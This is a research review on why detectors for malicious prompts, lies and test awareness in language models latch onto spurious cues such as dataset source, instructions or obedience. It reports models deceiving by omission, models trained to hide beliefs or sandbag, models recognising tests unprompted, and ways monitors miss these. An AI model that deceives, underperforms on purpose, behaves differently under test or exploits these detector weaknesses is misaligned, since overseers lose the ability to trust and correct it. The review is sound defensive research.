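When developers combine existing datasets to train a detector of malicious prompts, they can add a broader cue than the stock refusals or question words inside a text, because the dataset a prompt came from may reveal its label. Similarly, the pneumonia network could tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's and use that difference to help predict the diagnosis.

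### Building a collection from existing datasets

Some malicious prompts are open requests for something harmful. Jailbreaks are designed to bypass a model's safety training, often through role play. Prompt injections are designed to replace the instructions a model is following. An indirect injection hides the new instructions in an email, a web page or other material the model reads while working for a user.

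Attack datasets often contain no ordinary requests, so developers tend to take the two from different sources. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, while Dolly contains only ordinary instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that the standard datasets also cover different parts of the problem, such as direct injections, indirect injections or jailbreaks, so the source can reveal the type of attack as well as the label. JailbreakBench, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combines with AdvBench, avoids this flaw by including both harmful and benign prompts on similar themes.

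Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* measures the consequences on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, the collection looked like this:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely malicious | 6 | 23,120 |
| Entirely benign | 5 | 40,922 |
| Mixed | 6 | 40,992 |

Fomin's counts imply that a rule would label about 90% of these prompts correctly if it ignored what each prompt asks for and guessed the more common label in its dataset. Ranking every prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

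### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts from the activations of four language models. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with held-out-source evaluation, leaving out one dataset at a time and computing a single AUROC from all the predictions:

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
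| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gaps range from about 0.08 to 0.17. In a partial run, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.910 on held-out datasets, no better than the 8B model.

Results for single datasets vary more. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe's accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with its accuracy when the whole dataset was new. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

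| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so the small gaps for SafeGuard and Deepset mean little. But the probe flagged 17% of Enron, a dataset of ordinary company emails, as malicious when Fomin left it out of training. A likely reason is that other emails in the training data came from BIPIA and LLMail, two collections of indirect injections that are at least 95% malicious, so without Enron, an email's layout was a good sign of an attack.

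The held-out AUROC of 0.912 is hard to interpret exactly because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. Such pooling can make the score too low, as Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Leaving out malicious examples lowers the malicious share of the training data, so the classifier tends to give lower scores to everything, including the malicious examples it is tested on. In their experiment on random data, leaving out one example at a time gave logistic regression an average AUROC of 0.23, although a fair test would give 0.5. In Fomin's collection, leaving out Mosscap lowers the malicious share from 47% to 41%, but the probes gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias.

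Duplicate prompts and comparisons between sources may also make the score too high. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so leaving out one benign dataset did not remove all its prompts from training. The pooled score also includes comparisons between sources, as in the pneumonia study. A probe could learn the general style of instruction collections from OpenOrca and then correctly classify Dolly's prompts as benign without judging their content. Comparing prompts only within a dataset avoids this. In the six mixed datasets, the held-out AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

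### Gaps on mixed datasets

Single-class datasets cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appears on mixed datasets, where knowing the dataset does not reveal the label. On five mixed datasets, accuracy averaged 12.5 percentage points higher in cross-validation than on held-out data, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Including BIPIA raises the average to 41.1 points, but 95% of its prompts are malicious, so it is almost a single-class dataset.

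A probe can learn wording that malicious prompts share in one dataset but that doesn't indicate malice in others. Datasets may also define "malicious" differently. The attacks in Deepset include politically biased prompts, while those in Qualifire are jailbreaks and role play. A probe trained on one definition will appear to make errors on the other.

The 12.5-point figure appears to come from restricting only the test data to mixed-class datasets. If so, the probes were still trained on single-class datasets, and cues from those could account for part of the gap. Training only on mixed-class datasets would show how much.

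### Sparse autoencoder features and the retention score

A single number in a model's activations usually reflects several unrelated concepts, which makes a probe's weights hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word. The one Fomin used for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, which researchers infer from the texts that activate it most strongly.

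A probe can use these features as inputs. In one role-play jailbreak, a feature that seems to represent toxic role play had an activation of 1.62 and a probe weight of 9.84, so it added about 16 to the prompt's score.

The features also contain a lot of information about a prompt's source. A classifier that used them to identify the dataset was 96.6% accurate, compared with 89.1% using the original activations and 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. As with the scanner information in models of blood cells, the malicious-prompt probe doesn't have to use this information, but Fomin found some evidence that it does. The 16 directions that best identify the dataset contained 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

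To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin defined a retention score. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The score is the smallest ratio of the two:

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8, and there are three datasets:

| Dataset left out | New weight | New weight / 0.8 |
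|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

The retention is 0.125, because the feature loses seven-eighths of its weight without dataset B. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. If the weight changes sign, the ratio is negative and the score becomes zero.

By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% in Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. Llama's would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good signs of an attack until Fomin left out the relevant dataset.

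A low score shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be legitimate. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcut features. Its prompts all begin with the same instructions, which give the model a secret password that the user then tries to extract. A feature that detects those instructions is a shortcut, but one that detects attempts to extract a secret is legitimate and could still lose its weight in the same way, because no other dataset in the collection specialises in such attacks.

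The score can also miss shortcuts. If a plain, brief style marks benign prompts in both Dolly and OpenOrca, leaving out either dataset may hardly change that style's weight. Taking the minimum also ignores increases, so a weight that triples when one dataset is left out can still have a retention near 1. If two features nearly always occur together, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the probe's decisions, which makes a feature look unstable when nothing important has changed.

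Removing all 14 features lowered the average held-out AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features contained the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. None of the seven standard repairs in the study closed it.

### Probes, word counts and sanitised prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sets that each combined one malicious dataset with one benign one, so a prompt's source fully determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

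They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with either of two malicious datasets, and tested them on datasets that were new to the probes. The ranges cover seven language models:

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on Dolly (benign) | Accuracy on HarmBench (malicious) | Accuracy on AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

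When trained with ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. Sentence form could explain this, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as benign would do very well on the datasets it was trained on and miss most of the harmful instructions in others. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

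Part of the collapse may come from a misplaced threshold rather than poor ranking. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, although the probes still ranked prompts there better than chance. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

To find out whether the probes detected more than wording, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, mostly above 95%, so accuracy on such prompts can't show whether the probes detected anything more than wording.

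In their next experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as benign, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the sanitised prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing. They conclude that the probes also rely on alarming words, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

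The evidence that the probes rely on phrasing would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had reported what happens when GPT-4o paraphrases the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes classified those as harmless too, they would be relying on phrasing, but if they still flagged them, they would also be detecting something about harm. The sanitised prompts are also rather odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose words that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the false alarms may come from that resemblance.

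When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models to classify the original prompts directly, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset. These prompts are easy to classify, but the result suggests that the probes failed to use information that the models had.

Other probes have transferred much better. Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a single direction to 100 examples of each class and reported an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 language models, with good results on three held-out collections of harmful prompts and on benign prompts chosen to be difficult. A misplaced threshold doesn't affect AUROC, which may explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. The two studies also used different training data and fitting methods, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences caused the disagreement.

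### An AUROC below 0.10

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports an even larger drop. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper treats this as evidence that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

A keyword counter would have an AUROC of 0.5 on prompts with no keywords left to count. The probe's AUROC of 0.10 means that it scores the benign prompt higher in about 90% of pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. The edited prompts must therefore still differ systematically by class, and the probe responds to that difference in the wrong direction.

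Suppose a probe adds one point for each alarming word. If researchers delete every alarming word from both classes, all prompts score zero, every pair of malicious and benign prompts ties, and the AUROC is 0.5. If they delete the words only from the malicious prompts, and nine in ten benign prompts contain one, such as "kill" in a question about a Python process, the benign prompt scores higher in 90% of pairs and ties in the rest. The AUROC is then 0.05. Deleting words can also leave one class shorter or less grammatical than the other, and the probe may associate those traits with benign text. For a similar reason, the speech detectors that Shim and colleagues tested had error rates of up to 100% after an alteration moved from one class to the other.

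So the fall is good evidence that the probes are sensitive to the edit, but not that they had learned only keywords. Deleting the same number of random words would show how much of the effect comes from damaging the text. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show how much information about the label remains. The paper also tests the probes on benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. This test avoids damaging the text, and the standard probes had weaknesses there too.

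### New attacks and unfamiliar formats

A held-out dataset may differ from the training data in attack type as well as source. A detector trained on jailbreaks can fail on indirect injections without having used any shortcut, so some of the gap between cross-validation and held-out performance may come from the new type of attack.

A classifier can score lower when some types of attack are withheld from training. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three attack types missing from the training data made up most of the test attacks. But the prompts came from shared templates, and 70% of the random split's test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, so repeated wording as well as familiar attacks could explain the perfect score.

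Fomin compared leaving out single datasets with leaving out whole categories of attack. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the whole category was left out, as the novelty explanation predicts. Accuracy barely changed for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) or indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%). In those two categories, the source may matter more than the type of attack. Alternatively, the datasets within each category may have so little in common that each was already a new kind of attack. For example, the instructions in InjecAgent are hidden in the results of software tools, while those in BIPIA are hidden in emails, code and tables.

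New attacks can't explain false alarms on benign data such as the Enron emails. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) also found false alarms in released detectors. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. It gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00.

Liu also separated the effect of familiar attacks from that of familiar formats. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in the database records of a simulated shop. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar attack. Its training data had also included complete inputs in the format of BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% even though every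 test attack was new.

Only nine attacks in the shop test were unfamiliar, and BIPIA may be easier, so the comparison is rough. Still, PIGuard did not visibly benefit from familiar attacks when the format was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs's detector did best on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of the injections at the same false alarm rate. Liu found no exact copies of either benchmark's attacks in the agent-related part of that detector's training data, but the data did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. This suggests training detectors on both harmless and malicious examples in the format they will screen, because adding attacks in other formats may not help.

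## What lie detectors for language models pick up instead of lying

In training data for lie detectors, the instruction given to the model often reveals the label, just as the source dataset can in collections of malicious prompts. The simplest way to get examples of a language model lying is to tell it to lie. A linear probe can then separate lies from honest replies by recognising the instruction, or the model's compliance with it. Neither cue will help the probe when a model lies without being instructed to.

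### How the instruction becomes the label

Much later work builds on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert a fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, into two transcripts as the model's reply. In one transcript, the reply follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. In the other, the word "honest" becomes "deceptive". They record the model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply except the last five, then train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the transcript contains.

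Dropping the last five tokens removes one shortcut, because the text breaks off at "The blue whale is the", before the probe can classify the statement as true or false. But the two transcripts now differ only in the instruction, so the instruction determines the label. The hope is that an instruction to deceive produces an intention to deceive, and that the probe will detect the same intention in a model that has its own reasons for deceiving.

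This has some support, since the probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 in settings quite unlike the training data, such as concealing insider trading. The original paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from single-token scores, although the method averages the scores over each reply. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect AUROC.

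Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of token. On Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The result fits equally well with the probes capturing features of the instructions.

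The standard wording also works badly on some kinds of deception. On one part of MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to lie, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually ranked the honest reply as the more deceptive one. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many wordings after seeing the results.

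### True and false answers under the same persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For example, a system prompt tells the model that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the user asks whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. In character, the model says that the government faked it. As the default assistant, the same model says that the landing was real.

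Three models each answered 1,486 such questions both in and out of character, giving 8,916 responses. The first author checked them by hand. The study counts a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie.

If each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, a detector can infer the label from the persona. The researchers therefore made a second version of the test in which both the true and the false answer appear under the persona's prompt, so the prompt alone can no longer distinguish them.

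The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and Cooney, as well as one by Zou and colleagues, one by Cundy and Gleave, and one based on work by Marks, Tegmark and Bürger. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | What differs between honest and dishonest training examples | AUROC, each answer under its own prompt | AUROC, both under the persona's prompt |
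|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Scenario that favours honesty or deceit, and the reply | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Zou | Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Cooney | Instruction to be honest or to lie, and the reply | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy | Reply only | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | Statement only | 0.899 | 0.885 |

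The table leaves out three variants that did poorly even when each answer kept its own prompt. Two of them came from a single yes-or-no question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?"

Cooney's probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama, so it ranked the false answer as more honest in about two-thirds of pairs. On Llama, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, all four probes trained on prompts that differed between honest and dishonest examples lost at least 0.097 when the prompt stopped revealing the label. Cundy's probe, whose training pairs share a prompt, hardly changed on Llama and improved on both Gemma models. This is good evidence that probes learn from leaked instructions, but leakage can't be the whole explanation, because the Marks/Bürger probe also learned without differing instructions and still fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

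A probe could fail just because an answer was moved to a prompt that did not produce it. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the default assistant's prompt. Cooney's probe then scored 0.991, so moving the answer does not explain its failure under the persona. Zou's probe scored only 0.602, lower than under the persona, so the check does not rule out that explanation for Zou's probe.

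### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Scores well below 0.5 suggest that some probes track a property, possibly likelihood, that usually accompanies truth but was reversed under the persona's prompt. When each answer kept its own prompt, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 83% of pairs. Under the persona's prompt, the model would normally give the false answer.

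von Klinski and colleagues built three tests, each of which sets truth against one such property:

| Property | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Wrong answers have earned points for many rounds, and the model must now say whether 11 is prime | Yes | No |
| Persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, but its reply need not agree with Nora | 42 | 13 |
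| Obedience | The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the researchers' own new probe in the last row:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
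| Cundy | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| von Klinski | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe in the table scored below chance on obedience. Cundy's probe ranked the correctly formatted false answer as more honest in 97% of pairs. As in the comparisons between pairs of text features, this means that obedience affects the score more than truth does, at least for sums in brackets, though truth may still have some effect.

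A probe's score on the obedience test also doesn't reliably predict whether it will fail on the personas. Cundy's probe scored lowest on that test, yet it was the best of the earlier probes when both answers appeared under the persona's prompt, where the true answer is also the disobedient one. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.171 on the personas. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain. One possible confounder for Cooney's probe is that the model is asked "Did you lie?" and the probe reads the activations at the answer. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may treat a true statement about the Moon landing as a lie, because the character would.

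### Training on answers that disobey

The new probe learns from statements about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training examples are plain statements, such as that Krasnodar is in Russia, and a third are negated statements. In the remaining third, the system prompt instructs the model to give a wrong answer. For example, it tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as honest.

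In those examples, the honest answer disobeys the instructions and is also very unlikely, because the models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get this third of the training data wrong, while one that relied on truth would get all of it right.

The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and obedience are partly due to its training data, which reversed the same associations that the tests reverse. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are unsurprising. The probe's score on the persona's belief is less directly due to that data, but several earlier probes did nearly as well on that test.

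The results on the 15 personas are more informative, because the training data contain no characters of that kind. On Llama, the new probe scored 0.980 when each answer had its own prompt and 0.976 when both had the persona's prompt. A probe of the same design trained without the disobedient answers scored 0.899 and 0.885, respectively. Adding these answers only for cities and Spanish words gave almost the full improvement, so the extra topic of chemical symbols was not the cause.

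Even this test partly overlaps with the training data, since truth and obedience conflict in both. The new probe also scored lower than Cundy's on Gemma 3 with both answers under the persona's prompt (0.900 versus 0.934). Its weakest result there was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may store facts about richly described fictional worlds together with facts about the real one.

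### Deception without an instruction

A detector can score very well overall and still miss most of the lies that a model tells without being instructed to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used lie detectors to decide which replies a more reliable but more expensive reviewer should check during training. In their scenarios, an AI system has information about a problem, such as a failed security check, and a user asks a relevant question. A reply is truthful if it discloses the problem and deceptive if it hides it. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one.

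Most of the deceptive replies came from models instructed to deceive, but 271 of 2,979 from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger came without that instruction. The researchers compared each deceptive reply with the truthful reply to the same scenario. When the deception was instructed, the detectors scored the deceptive reply higher in 90% to 100% of pairs. When it was uninstructed, they did so in 53% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model and the detector's training data. At the working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed deceptive replies and 2% of the larger model's.

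The overall AUROC doesn't show this, just as it didn't for collapsed lungs without a drain, because uninstructed deception makes up only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies are subtle. They mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclose almost as much as the corresponding truthful reply. In one case, a reply from a logistics system praises the system's safety record, then discloses that explosive devices passed through undetected. The "truthful" reply is much the same, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09.

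This explanation is plausible. The detectors trained on ready-made replies had no differing instructions to learn from, yet they also missed uninstructed deception, so the difference is probably at least partly in the lies themselves. A model that follows an order to deceive may do so more blatantly. Comparing instructed and uninstructed lies of equal subtlety would be a better test. The logistics example also suggests that some of the missed "lies" are not clearly lies. But a model trying to deceive has good reason to be subtle, so the detector's weakness on subtle replies matters in practice.

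The detectors also raised more false alarms when they were trained on a different kind of data or on other models' replies. For all but the smallest models, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies at a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive ones. For Qwen models, a detector trained on MASK flagged more than 30%. A detector trained on other models' replies flagged over half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful replies at the strictest settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the lack of representative training data is probably the main obstacle to using their method.

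### Sarcasm and rehearsed lines

People and models can say false things without trying to deceive anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on Llama 3.3 70B with replies that might look deceptive but weren't meant to mislead. In separate tests, the model completed facts sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and recited a student's false excuse for late homework as an actor rehearsing a scene.

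The researchers labelled all of these replies honest, so every flag was a false alarm. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies in these three tests, but their false alarm rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line or spoke as a visiting alien. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of replies and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%.

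These results show that the probes don't react to all deceptive text, since the translations contain such text too. The translations and paraphrases often also included ordinary helpful sentences, which may have lowered the average score. Some of the alien's statements were true, such as its statement in the published example that Russia is the largest country.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or the topic of deception, and they limit the finding to these probes. A false alarm rate at one threshold doesn't show how real lies would score relative to sarcasm. If lies scored even higher than sarcasm, a stricter threshold could separate the two.

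The new probe from the persona study would probably also flag sarcasm, because it learned to treat any factual falsehood as dishonest. von Klinski and colleagues would count that as correct if the statement contradicted the default assistant. They classify a medieval physician's false claims as lies, reasoning that false information can harm users whatever the reason for it, whereas Gupta and colleagues classify a medieval peasant's false claims as honest because the character doesn't know they are false. No detector can satisfy both definitions, so a detector's score on role-play depends partly on which definition the evaluator chose.

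### Deciding which statements are lies

Under a common definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believes, which they can't observe directly. Levinstein and Herrmann raised this problem in *Still no lie detector for language models*. They also showed that probes trained to recognise true statements could misclassify the negations of those statements, which suggests that the probes had learned something other than truth.

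Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to establish whether a model is lying. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to give that answer without any belief about the sky's color. The answer is the same in all three cases, so if a detector fails to flag it, the detector may have missed a lie or there may have been no lie to find. Instructions to play a role raise the same difficulty, because a model might sincerely adopt the character's beliefs.

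Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of test models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Errors in a dataset's answer key can also cause honest answers to be labelled as lies. One dataset counts a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in a harmless context and incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checker can be wrong too, but many of the answers labelled as lies may have been correct.

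How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. An auditor looking for any sign of misbehaviour can use a detector that responds to something associated with lying, and can test it on models that visibly misbehave. A developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal needs a detector that tracks what the model believes, and so needs examples in which the model's belief is well established.

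### Test models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to supply such examples. They trained 13 models to write out their reasoning before answering, state a secret in that reasoning and deny it in the answer. For instance, one model's reasoning includes that the user is female, but its answer denies having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the denials in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief that the answer contradicted.

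The written reasoning could be a learned script, so the researchers also looked for effects of the belief on unrelated tasks. For example, when a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, a model trained to assume its user is a woman chooses the feminine form "allée". Across such tasks, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. The researchers ran these extra checks only on the gender and maths models, not the other four types.

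They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that a prompt had told to lie, using balanced accuracy (averaged over lies and honest replies) as well as AUROC. One detector asks the model 50 unrelated questions after its reply and classifies the pattern of answers:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
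|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance while its AUROC was still 0.75, so much of that failure comes from a misplaced threshold, as with some probes for harmful prompts. All three detectors worked better on more capable models when tested on prompted lies, which would reassure someone who ran no other tests.

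To test whether the training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the same secret about the user's gender in an ordinary model's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on those lies, so the training probably did cause its lower score on the trained models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50, which is chance, so it already failed on this kind of lie without any special training.

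A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that the written reasoning revealed, which favours a detector that reads it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. A verified test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already exposes.

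The low scores do not show that all probes fail on such models. On the same seven types of hidden behaviour, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for a new probe, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the older one reads one layer at one token. But the comparison still uses only lies where the model's written reasoning reveals its goal, and the new probe was run with that reasoning present. Some of its advantage could come from traces of a plan the model had already written down.

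## What probes for test awareness measure

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers want to measure it because a safety test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both situations, and a model that recognises the test might not. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, just as they cannot directly observe whether it believes what it says.

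Developers usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before answering, where it sometimes remarks that a prompt looks like a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A probe might detect recognition that a model leaves out of its text.

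### Building a probe from paired prompts

The standard method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). In a typical pair of prompts, a user asks the model whether it is aware of being evaluated and offers "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. The reply is A in one copy and B in the other. The researchers record the activations at the reply, average them separately over the "Yes" and "No" copies, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the model's activations. They score a new prompt by measuring how far the activations at each token lie along that direction and taking the average.

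Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use). On Llama 3.3 70B it reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations.

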